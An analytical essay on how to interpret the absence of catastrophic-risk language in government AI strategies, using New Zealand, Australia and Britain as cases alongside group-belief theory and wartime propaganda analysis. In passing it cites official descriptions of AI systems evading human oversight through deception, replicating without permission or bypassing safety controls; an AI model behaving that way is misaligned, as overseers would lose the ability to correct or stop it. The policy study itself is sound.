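# Low concern or low framing: what official AI documents reveal about governments' views of catastrophic risk

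## What official AI documents say about catastrophe and what their silence leaves open

Since the late 2010s, governments have published strategies, laws, guidelines and joint declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these texts discuss growth, skills, privacy and fairness at length but contain little or nothing about the possibility that AI might kill as many people as a great pandemic or a war. Outsiders often have only the published texts from which to judge how seriously a government takes that possibility. They can read the gap as low concern, meaning that officials think the danger is improbable, minor or not theirs to act on, or as framing, meaning that officials do worry but have chosen to present AI to their audience as a different kind of problem.

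In July 2025, New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published the country's first AI strategy, which runs to some twenty pages and is addressed mainly to companies. MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers biased systems, the privacy of customer data, a shortage of AI skills and the fear that AI displaces workers. It does not contain the words catastrophe or extinction, and it does not discuss AI systems escaping human control. MBIE comes closest when it remarks that media coverage "often emphasises dystopian scenarios", which it counts among the reasons businesses doubt that AI will pay.

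The strategy's omission of catastrophe can be read in two ways, and nothing in the text settles which is right. On the first reading, the ministry went through the worries that surround AI and did not include catastrophe, so the government is not worried about it. The second reading considers what else New Zealand has signed. In October 2024, nine months before the strategy, it joined the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came from the first AI Safety Summit, held in England. Its signatories affirmed a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On this reading, the government is worried about catastrophe but kept that worry out of a document meant to encourage investment.

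### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes death or damage at least on the scale of a great pandemic or war. Extinction risk is its extreme case, but public debate mixes the two up. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the American security think tank CNAS, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers proposed separating them by how well states can cope. Emergencies and disasters call for local and regional responses. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in human extinction. The distinction matters when interpreting governments' statements, because an official may find talk of extinction fanciful and still plan for a biological attack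 that AI made easier.

Loss of control refers to a route to harm rather than the size of the harm. It means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is wider, covering people who passively cede control as well as systems that actively undermine it. A catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, for example if a person uses an obedient system to design a pathogen. So a government that has written about one of these dangers has not necessarily written about the others, and a reader who searches for only one will miss some of the relevant text.

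The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains the starkest public wording, a single sentence dated 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The non-profit's list of notable signatories includes a former president of Estonia but no serving minister.

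Governments mostly use a different vocabulary. New Zealand's strategy adopts the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, which are typical: inclusive growth; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. This responsible-AI language describes qualities that a system or an organisation ought to have, whereas the 2023 sentence names an outcome and compares its size to that of other disasters. The two vocabularies do not contradict each other. "Safety" in the OECD list could cover a faulty diagnostic tool or a system that nobody can switch off, and readers cannot tell from the word alone which the drafters had in mind.

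When an AI policy written in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, did not mention catastrophic risk, the simplest explanation was that its drafters had never come across the idea. That explanation is now much weaker. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that by September 2026, a resignation post in which an Anthropic researcher accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives had drawn over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Senator Bernie Sanders was convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers. Much of this debate was American and in English, and a viral post does not prove that a ministry elsewhere has studied the risk. Still, an official drafting an AI policy after that month could hardly have avoided hearing of it.

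### Who writes official documents, and for whom

An official document is a text issued in a government's name. These documents differ in who drafts them and who is meant to read them, and both affect whether they would be expected to mention catastrophe. Internal briefs count too, although officials write them for colleagues and the public sees them late or never.

| Document | Usual drafters | Main readers |
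|---|---|---|
| National strategy | An economic, science or digital ministry | Companies, investors, other ministries |
| Statute | Government lawyers and legislators | Courts, regulators, those who must comply |
| Guideline | A ministry or regulator | Firms and public servants who use AI |
| Summit declaration | Diplomats of several governments, by negotiation | Other governments, AI developers, the press |
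| Speech | A leader's advisers | The people in the room, then voters and foreign capitals |
| Risk register | A central office for emergencies | Emergency planners and, where published, the public |
| Internal brief | Officials | A minister or the cabinet |

Only the risk register exists to list grave dangers. Britain's Cabinet Office publishes one, the *National Risk Register 2025*, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites. If a register of that kind left out AI catastrophe, the omission would need explaining, unlike the same omission from a guide for small businesses. Silence in a statute is hard to interpret for a different reason. Legislators write duties and penalties, and they can create a duty with catastrophe in mind without stating that motive in the text.

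The same government can therefore look different from one document to the next. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* sorts national strategies into four archetypes. It places the United States in a growth-oriented group based on its 2025 Action Plan, but notes that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group. Silence can also be partial. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that, among 684 US federal AI documents, most of those that mention a given risk spend no more than a few sentences on it.

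New Zealand's experience suggests that internal briefs may not settle whether a government's silence about catastrophe reflects low concern or a choice of framing. Its AI strategy went to ministers with a Cabinet paper marked "in confidence", which the government later released as MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025). In it, the science minister asked colleagues for a clear signal, at home and abroad, that the country supports the uptake of AI, and argued that a public position mattered for overseas rankings and for attracting foreign capital. This is good evidence about the strategy's intended audience. But the paper does not mention catastrophe either, and it was not private in any strong sense, since its last numbered paragraph before the recommendations records the minister's intention to publish it. The Privacy Commissioner did object, in a comment included at the office's request, that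 the strategy and its work programme "miss the chance to fully consider risks", but the gaps the Commissioner went on to describe concerned existing regulation and privacy law.

Some government papers on AI are not public. In May 2024 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) answered a request for briefings on AI, counter-terrorism and public safety. Its response, *Official Information Act request relating to security briefings related to AI* (2024), records that DPMC withheld one document in full, along with a set of confidential briefings to the Prime Minister, on grounds that included national security. The request did not ask about catastrophe, so those briefings may not mention it. DPMC did release draft remarks for the Prime Minister to give in July 2021 to a summit of the US National Security Commission on AI. Even for that audience, the Prime Minister was to promise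 "an ethical and human-centric framework" and speak at length about the role of algorithms in radicalising terrorists.

### Five states behind a silent text

An official AI document's silence about catastrophe can have at least five explanations, though people usually choose between low concern and framing.

The people who drafted the strategy may never have considered catastrophic risk, since the officials who negotiate at summits are seldom the ones who write advice for business. It is harder to believe that New Zealand's government as a whole had not considered it after two international declarations, and the Cabinet paper names DPMC and the foreign ministry among the agencies that contributed to the strategy.

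Officials may have considered the risk and dismissed it. Some experts would probably agree with them, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. MBIE's phrase about dystopian scenarios is consistent with that explanation, but it could also have come from officials who had reached no view on the risk and were frustrated that companies cited films as a reason not to buy software.

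A government that says little about catastrophic risk may still take it seriously but rank it low, or leave it to others. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with national strategies from thirteen countries. Discussion of safety was overwhelmingly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and jobs, with little attention to the dangers of increasingly capable frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They consider the explanation that governments short of clinics and power stations treat AI safety as a luxury good, but find it incomplete, partly because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already present in Africa. That objection is fair for those harms, but it has much less force against a government that puts off thinking about catastrophe,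 which is more distant and uncertain. Their essay opens with a quotation from Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", which ranks AI as the lesser worry but does not mean that he was unworried by it.

Countries that build no frontier models can easily leave catastrophic risk to others. New Zealand's strategy states that the country intends to adopt AI rather than compete with OpenAI or Google. The Bletchley Declaration assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" to the developers of frontier systems, so a government could endorse all of it and still conclude that the work falls to companies in California.

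A government may also take the risk seriously without saying so. Such reticence is not limited to governments. The preamble to the 2023 extinction statement, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged that it can be difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. New Zealand provides a mild example. An in-confidence draft of its strategy from June 2025, released on request as *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), discusses AI "risks that could be exploited by state, criminal, and terrorist actors" and promises that intelligence agencies will scan for future threats. It also names the AI Safety Summits as meetings worth attending. Both passages were gone by July, so at least some of the published strategy's silence about danger was an editorial choice. They may have been cut because MBIE reorganised the whole document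 around barriers to uptake between the two versions. The draft contains nothing on catastrophe, so it does not show that MBIE removed a warning about it.

Finally, the government may have expressed the worry in other words. In May 2024 ministers from New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and about twenty other countries, with a representative of the European Union, agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote of "severe risks" from models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or that might "evade human oversight" through deception or by replicating without permission. The second risk is what the field calls loss of control, though the statement doesn't use that term, "catastrophe" or "extinction". The July 2025 strategy has no equivalent passage, only general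 references to new risks and to harmful or negligent use, so this explanation looks weak for that document.

Ignorance, dismissal, low priority and reticence can also coexist in different parts of one government. New Zealand's record makes simple ignorance implausible for the state as a whole, but it doesn't rule out the other three.

### What depends on the reading

Diplomats have the most immediate use for the distinction. Suppose an envoy wants a silent government to back an agreement on testing frontier models. If its officials have never considered the risk, a technical briefing might change their position. If they have considered and dismissed it, the envoy will need better evidence or a different argument. Officials who rank the risk low may sign an agreement that requires little of them. Those who worry in private may prefer a closed meeting to a public statement, but an envoy who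 mistakes their silence for indifference may never ask for the meeting. Those who already speak of "severe risks" will want that phrase in the text.

Researchers can mismeasure concern if they score governments by whether their documents mention catastrophe. They would give New Zealand a one for the Bletchley Declaration and a zero for the strategy, and could report that concern fell between October 2024 and July 2025 when only the type of document had changed. Later users of such a dataset tend not to check the original documents, so the error can persist.

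How funders interpret a country's silence on catastrophic risk affects what they pay for. A foundation that takes the silence for ignorance will fund workshops to raise awareness, which is wasteful if the officials who attend have been going to safety summits for two years and lack only the staff or mandate to act on what they heard. A foundation that assumes officials are privately worried may make an equally costly mistake by funding a testing laboratory that no minister intends to use.

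## What it means for a government to be concerned

A government can believe that AI might kill millions of people and still do nothing about it, because concern has several parts that vary separately. Officials judge how likely a catastrophe is and how severe it would be, and they rank it against other demands on money and attention. They also differ in how responsible they feel for dealing with it and how ready they are to act, meaning to give something up to reduce the risk. People who say that a government "isn't worried" usually mean that one of these is low, often without considering which.

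### Where the parts separate

In a country of five million people, one official might see a one-in-ten chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 500. A colleague might consider that attack far-fetched but see a one-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills everyone. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 50 expected deaths for the attack and 500 for the extinction event, counting only the country's current population. If a survey asked both officials how likely an AI disaster was, the colleague would appear much less concerned.

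Now suppose a minister in the same country puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills the whole population at 5 per cent, but thinks that only Washington and Beijing can affect it. That is 250,000 expected deaths, so the minister is very alarmed on probability and severity but feels almost no responsibility. Readiness to act need not be nil as well, unless the country's influence is truly zero. If its diplomats and researchers could cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4.999 per cent, that would save 50 lives in expectation, and governments routinely pay for policies that save 50 lives. Even a small state that cannot change the odds of a catastrophe may be able to limit the damage from one that falls short of extinction, by storing food or making sure hospitals can run without networks. So the minister's view is a fair reason to leave catastrophe out of an industrial strategy, but not out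 of an emergency plan.

A government can also act on a risk that its officials think is tiny or nonexistent. An emergency planner may prepare for a risk they consider tiny because that is their job. A science minister who thinks the risk is nonsense may fund an AI safety institute because three allies have one and the Prime Minister is about to visit them. Spending on a risk therefore does not prove that a government is concerned about it.

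### From officials' beliefs to a government's

The cases so far have each involved one person, but a cabinet has many members, each with their own views. The simplest way to derive the government's view from theirs is the summative account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes to the philosopher Anthony Quinton. On this account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it.

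Margaret Gilbert found this unsatisfactory. In one of her counterexamples, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company's dress code committee and telephone committee happen to have the same members. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. It still seems right to say that the dress code committee holds this view and the telephone committee does not. In *Modelling collective belief*, Gilbert (1987) proposed that a group believes what its members jointly accept, which need not match what most of them think privately.

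The same ministers may approve an AI strategy in a cabinet's economic committee and hear about AI-designed pathogens in its security committee. If a committee believes whatever most of its members believe, both committees hold the same belief about catastrophe, although only the security committee has discussed it. If a committee instead believes what its members jointly accept, the two committees' beliefs can differ. Ministers can also jointly accept a claim that none of them personally believes, for example by endorsing a summit declaration about catastrophe for the sake of an alliance.

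In *Group Belief*, Shokri (2025) ties a group's belief more closely to what its individual members believe. On this account, a group believes something when enough members believe it in light of the group's considerations and also believe that most of the others do. An industry ministry might then believe, as a ministry, that slow adoption is the main problem with AI, even if half its staff privately worry about extinction. Such a ministry would not be concealing its views by writing a strategy about adoption.

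### Three ministries and a silent strategy

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit raised a harder problem for inferring beliefs from a collective text. Suppose three ministries must decide whether a national strategy should discuss loss of control. They agree that it should if and only if AI could escape control and the state can do something about that, but they disagree about the facts.

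| Ministry | Could AI escape control? | Can the state do something about it? | Include it in the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ministry's position is consistent. Yet a majority accepts that AI could escape control, a majority accepts that the state can do something about it, and the ministries still vote two to one to leave the risk out of the strategy. An outsider would be wrong to infer from the omission either that most ministries doubted the danger or that most thought nothing could be done about it.

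The ministries could instead vote on the two factual questions and apply the rule to the results. The strategy would then mention loss of control, against the wishes of B and C. If the rule had a third condition, for example that a strategy for business is the right place to raise the matter, the group's judgement could differ from that of every member. If each ministry rejects a different condition, each condition passes by two votes to one and the passage goes in, although all three ministries wanted it out.

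List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe the voting problem as an instance of a general theorem that they had proved two years earlier. The version in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, which Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, set out, has four conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any consistent and complete views that the members bring to it.
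- Collective rationality: the group's resulting views are themselves consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: every member's views have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure can satisfy all four. Majority voting on each question violates collective rationality, as the table shows. Voting on the factual questions alone restores consistency but violates systematicity, because nobody counts the votes on inclusion. Letting one ministry decide everything violates anonymity.

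### Governments that do not vote

In most governments, one ministry usually drafts a strategy, others comment, and somebody senior settles any remaining disagreements. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), for example, names the industry department as the coordinator, in consultation with other agencies. Since this process is not a majority vote, a theorem about combining equal votes may seem to have little to do with it.

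Alexander and Morley raise this kind of objection against List and Pettit, drawing on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. Two men had chosen the whole first board, largely from people who already agreed with one another, so the full range of possible views never came up. A forceful faction then dominated the discussions. Some members gave the technical staff passages to insert word for word into drafts that the board would later vote on. The predecessor body, short of time and afraid of losing its authority, had approved a standard that it copied almost verbatim from its American counterpart. They argue that what the individuals wanted and how they dealt with each other explain the outcome in each case, so there is no need to posit a group with a mind of its own.

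A group may not have to reach a view on every question before it. Sometimes it is sensible to postpone a question and hope that it drops off the agenda. A government's AI strategy may omit catastrophic risk for this reason, in which case the omission reflects no judgement about that risk.

The objection does refute the idea that governments generally work like the three ministries. But the gap between beliefs and text remains, and if anything it is wider. The strategy discusses loss of control if A drafts it and only consults the others, but not if C is in charge. If any ministry can strike out a passage it dislikes, the strategy omits the subject whoever drafts it. The beliefs in the table are the same in every case, so a reader who doesn't know the procedure cannot infer them from the text.

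The inconsistency can also arise without a vote. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argued that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma. Governments avow theirs over years and through different people. Diplomats may accept at a summit that AI could evade human oversight, a budget committee may accept that testing would help, and a digital ministry may then publish a strategy that mentions neither. This can happen without any individual being inconsistent or evasive.

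### Who edited Australia's plan

Emails that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law (FOI 300299) show the department and its ministers' offices editing the final drafts of the country's National AI Plan in November 2025. On 6 November someone returned a short version of the draft with a file name ending in "MO edited", where MO stands for minister's office. The sender thought it was "generally looking much better" but wanted more on workers. Another edited version followed on 9 November, with a warning that the Assistant Minister and his team might want further changes, and a third on 16 November. On 27 November a policy adviser to Tim Ayres, the industry minister, circulated the latest text and noted that the office was "still waiting on final edits from PMO and Rishworth office", meaning the offices of the Prime Minister and of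 Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister.

Two versions of a single paragraph survive. In the version of 16 November, the government promised "consultation and co-design with workers" and spoke of maintaining fair workplace relations settings. By 27 November, the promise was of "meaningful consultation and co-design", and the government spoke of ensuring that those settings promote fairness. The paragraph in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) matches the later version word for word. So several political offices contributed to the plan, and somebody cared enough about the passage on workers to revise its wording. If the Prime Minister's office did send edits, they did not change this paragraph.

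The emails reveal nothing about catastrophe because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources removed nearly all the text of the drafts, along with most names. An adviser could have asked for a page on loss of control, or crossed one out, and the released documents would look the same. Nor do the redactions indicate that the subject was sensitive. The department's disclosure log describes the request as one for documents directly concerning the drafting and publication of one paragraph, and the redactions were made under a section of the Freedom of Information Act that covers information "irrelevant to the request", in the wording that the Department of Home Affairs reproduces with one of its own decisions. By contrast, when it released its submission on its AI safety institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) also invoked exemptions for Cabinet and deliberative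 material.

The published plan does show how the government divided the work. In the chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources leaves "the most serious risks posed by AI" to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. It adds that Home Affairs has coordinated a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. A note at the front distinguishes the plan from the work of the national security agencies. The space the industry department gave to catastrophe is therefore a poor measure of Australia's concern. The plan does not establish whether Home Affairs is concerned.

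### A warning that was not policy

In Britain the difficulty is the opposite one, because the government published a warning but declined to adopt it as policy. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, it released *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on the most capable AI models. The Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts for an annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The annex found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future systems could pose an existential threat if people misused them, failed to control them, or built them with the wrong goals. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely.

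The annex is headed "Not a statement of government policy", and the UK government repeats on the publication page that the discussion paper does not represent its policy. Newspapers paid little attention to this. The headline of City AM's *No10* wrongly attributed the finding to the Prime Minister's office, though Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had encouraged that association by giving a speech to accompany the paper's release. According to The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*, he planned to promise in the speech to address fears about AI "head-on".

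The disclaimer does not cover the whole of the main paper. The acknowledgements say that the paper does not represent a policy position, but the introduction says that "The UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed". This attributes a belief to the government, though a much weaker one than a belief that catastrophe is likely. The introduction also describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, a surprising choice for a paper that also covers loss of control.

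The annex is stronger evidence about some aspects of concern than others. It is clear about severity, since the threat it discusses is existential. It is vague about probability, since an official who cannot rule something out may think its chance is one in five or one in a million. It leans towards giving priority to present risks, and warns that attention to unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", partly because work on today's harms would help with some later ones. It spreads responsibility across industry, academia, civil society, governments and the public. On readiness to act, it states that it does not set out policy responses.

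The paper shows that the centre of the British government, at least, was aware of these risks in late 2023. Its annex sketched five scenarios for 2030, including one in which a company launches a system that may be able to bypass its safety controls. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, a later update, the Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the scenarios widely. This shows that officials planned with them, which is more than the disclaimer might suggest, but not that they expected any of them to come true. The paper deliberately left out largely benign futures to give policymakers difficult scenarios to test their plans against.

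### A definition that evidence could refute

Claims such as "Britain is concerned" and "Australia is not" are hard to test because they don't specify who is concerned or what would count as evidence against them. A usable definition has to specify the people, the date and the decision. A government is concerned about AI catastrophe, with respect to a particular decision at a particular date, if the people with the authority to make that decision think a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough to call for action from them, and would therefore decide differently than if they thought the risk negligible. The more they would give up to reduce the risk, the more concerned they are.

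A dated submission in which a minister accepts a drawback and gives the danger of catastrophe as the reason would support the claim that a government is concerned. A record of the same minister dismissing the danger as negligible, or refusing even a minor precaution because the danger was someone else's responsibility, would refute the claim for that decision. Without either kind of evidence, the claim remains unresolved.

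By this standard, the science minister who funds a safety institute to please allies is not concerned, however large the grant. The minister with the 5 per cent estimate is concerned if that belief would lead them to send an envoy to Washington or improve the emergency plan. If it would lead to no action, the minister is frightened but not concerned in this sense. Evidence that a small country can make a difference might change that, but a better estimate of the danger probably would not. The same is true of Ministry B, which already accepts that AI could escape control, whereas Ministry C would need convincing of the danger itself.

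## What framing is and why a government might not say what it fears

A government that is concerned about catastrophe can still leave it out of an AI strategy through framing. Framing is the use of selection and wording to present an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. In an influential 1993 article, the political scientist Robert Entman identified four functions of framing: defining a problem, naming a cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text need not include all four.

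Suppose a public laboratory uses an AI agent to design vaccines, and the agent can order DNA from a supplier without asking anyone. An official could describe this arrangement in two ways.

| Function | In responsible-AI language | As a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The agent works less well on diseases that mostly affect poor communities. | The agent could help someone make a pathogen that kills millions. |
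| Cause | Its developers trained it on records from rich hospitals and did not document the gaps. | It has enough biological knowledge to design a pathogen, and nobody checks its orders. |
| Moral judgement | The laboratory owes every patient fair treatment. | The laboratory has no right to expose the whole population to this danger. |
| Remedy | Audit the data, publish the results and name a responsible manager. | Stop the orders until outside testers have shown that the agent refuses dangerous requests. |

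Every statement in the table could be true of the same agent. An official who published only the responsible-AI version would not be lying, even if they were terrified of the pathogen. The choice of problem also narrows what anyone will ask the government to do, which matters because an audit takes a few weeks while a halt to orders stops the vaccine programme.

But an official who had never thought about pathogens would publish the same version. Every text leaves things out, so an omission alone is not evidence of concealment.

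### Text as a report and text as a tool

In 1959 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool named two ways of reading a text. In a representational reading, the words are evidence of what the author thinks, so a strategy that repeatedly mentions privacy comes from people who worry about privacy. In an instrumental reading, the words are a means of influencing an audience, and what they reveal depends on the circumstances in which the author used them.

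Early content analysts mostly avoided the second kind of reading. As Franzosi recounts in *Content Analysis*, they counted what was on the surface of a text and excluded intentions, partly because coders were more likely to agree about surface meaning. But a count still needs interpreting, even when a language model does the counting. Matilda White Riley and Clarice Stoll, in their encyclopedia article *Content Analysis*, point out that a frequency might reflect how strongly one person holds an attitude, how many people share it, or a calculation about how repetition will affect an audience. If the word "trust" appears sixty times in an AI strategy, the drafters may care about trust, six ministries may each have added a paragraph on it, or a communications adviser may believe that the public lacks trust.

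Harold Graves, who had organised the American government's wartime monitoring of foreign radio, explained the instrumental reading to Congress in 1944 with a story about a small boy. Asked who won a fight, the boy replies that his opponent didn't fight fair, and the listener knows that he lost. Graves argued that German broadcasts about Allied atrocities could similarly indicate that the war was going badly for Germany. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a declassified CIA memo, retells the story and adds that the congressmen would have accepted the inference about the boy more readily than the one about Germany. They knew how small boys talk about fights, but to trust the inference about German radio they would have needed to see earlier cases in which atrocity stories had coincided with defeats. Most outsiders who read AI strategies are in the congressmen's position,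 because they don't know how the ministry usually behaves.

### How wartime analysts inferred German intentions

Alexander George, one of the analysts who had studied German broadcasts for the US Federal Communications Commission, later assessed how well the method had worked. The analysts had first looked for fixed signs, such as a type of content that regularly appeared before an attack. According to George's *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), this failed because the Nazi leadership prepared the public differently for each action.

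The analysts then turned to what George called the indirect method, which works backward from a broadcast to the decisions behind it. An analyst first asked what the broadcast's makers wanted the audience to think, then what policy would make that aim worth pursuing, and finally what the leaders must have expected, or what situation they must have faced, to adopt that policy. The main argument was that the leaders would not pursue this aim, through this channel, at this moment, unless they were planning a certain kind of action.

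This only works if the analyst knows a good deal about the leaders' habits. According to George, the analyst has to know which actions the leaders prepare an audience for, which audience they prepare, what they want from it and which channels they use. The same plan can require opposite messages. Before an offensive, leaders may want to dampen exaggerated hopes at home while hiding the time and place from the enemy.

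British analysts used this kind of reasoning on German promises of retaliation with a new weapon, which turned out to be the V-weapons. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of the book in which George told the story, describes how the analysts assumed that the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in German power, and would take care not to promise retaliation more than three months ahead. From the date of the promises, they estimated when the Germans expected the weapon to be ready. The American analysts did less well on the same problem. They also missed German concern about North Africa, because nobody had briefed them to look for it and they kept looking for German views about an Allied landing across the Channel or in northern Europe.

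George checked the American inferences against captured German records and found 81 per cent of those that he could score to be accurate. That is an impressive rate, but it doesn't show how often an informed guess would have been right. The records were also an imperfect check. One of the main ones was Goebbels's diary, which was private but may still have been self-serving, since Doob noted in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* that Goebbels habitually magnified his own work.

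The success rate is little guide to how well anyone could infer concern from AI policy. The wartime analysts had daily output from media that one regime controlled, and they were often trying to predict events that would either happen or not. A national AI strategy appears every few years after several ministries have edited it, and no event will show whether its drafters put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent. George also accepted that the method fails if leaders skip the preparatory propaganda or prepare a small audience through confidential channels. His study does establish that someone who knows an author's habits well can infer a private judgement from a public text.

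### Four audiences for an AI strategy

Some direct evidence suggests that drafters of AI strategies think about how different readers will react. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) analysed 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020. One of the researchers also took part in three drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts. One adviser complained that "hysteria" about AI, especially in the media, was becoming unbearable, and spoke of creating momentum and a shared mandate for action. Another recalled that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric.

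Three interviews are not many, but they show that calming the public can be one of the aims of a strategy. Officials with that aim were not necessarily afraid in private, since an official who thinks the public's fears are silly has at least as good a reason to soothe them as one who shares them.

A minister who fears an AI catastrophe has two reasons not to tell voters. Some may panic, or at least ask what the government is doing about the danger, which is hard to answer if it is doing nothing. Others may ridicule the minister. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, wrote that AI executives who warn of the end of civilisation rely more on The Terminator and The Matrix than on facts. Those executives are rich enough to ignore such criticism, but a junior minister with a small majority might find it much harder to ignore.

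Fear of ridicule can also keep officials from speaking openly to one another. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived social pressure. Suppose seven of the ten officials drafting a strategy would like a page on loss of control, but each expects the others to find the idea ridiculous. Nobody proposes the page, and everyone takes the silence as confirmation. The strategy omits the subject even though nobody ordered the omission. If a respected colleague later raises it, the others may admit that they agree, and the next strategy will look like a sudden change of mind.

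Governments also write for trade partners. A country that exports software wants foreign regulators to accept its certificates, and the easiest way to show that its rules are compatible is to use the same terms as everyone else. Those terms are fairness, transparency and accountability, so its officials have a reason to write about them. If its strategy had a chapter on catastrophe and no partner's did, foreign officials might wonder whether new trade barriers were coming.

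Companies and investors may draw a similar conclusion and expect licences or bans. New Zealand's science minister openly argued for a strategy that would attract foreign investment, and a document written for that purpose is unlikely to mention mass death. A government that is planning restrictions has another reason to stay silent, because an early warning gives companies time to lobby against the rules or move elsewhere.

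In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with other governments and must also get the result past ministries, legislators and companies at home. Suppose a minister wants a treaty on testing frontier models, and the industry committee at home will accept tests but not licences. At the summit, the minister talks about severe risks. At home, the minister presents the same treaty as a way for local firms to earn the trust of foreign customers. Both descriptions may be honest, but anyone who reads only the domestic one will underrate the minister's concern. Putnam also observed that tight constraints at home can help a negotiator, who can claim that parliament will accept nothing more. The minister may therefore hide some concern from the other delegations too, because that claim is less convincing from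 someone who is visibly desperate for a deal.

Allies and rivals also have reasons to discount what a government tells them. Economists call messages cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check their claims. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information if the two sides want similar enough things.

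In a simple version of their model, a government has learned how dangerous a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ally considers every value equally likely. The ally wants to set its precautions at the true level of danger, but the government wants them 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level. If the ally believed exact numbers, the government would exaggerate, so the ally can't rely on them. The most informative credible system has only two messages, one for danger below 0.3 and one for danger above it. The ally responds with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the government wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

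If the gap between what the sender and receiver want reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information. This may be why a word such as "catastrophic" in a communiqué is so hard to turn into a probability. Friendly governments may mean little more than "high" when they use it with each other, and a rival's use or omission of the word need not mean anything.

### Withholding and habit

Often the drafters have no such motive and have simply written what such documents usually contain. The CIA memo illustrates how much habit matters. In 1971 the Chinese Foreign Ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about an alleged intrusion by an American plane. China had not retaliated after the previous 495, so an analyst could safely treat this one as routine. But in December 1978, Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that China had not used since its 1962 war with India, and Chinese troops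 entered Vietnam two months later.

If an AI strategy omits catastrophe and the previous one did too, the omission provides little new evidence of what the government believes. It would be more informative if the previous strategy had discussed loss of control. Even then, officials might have changed their minds about the danger, or only about what to tell readers.

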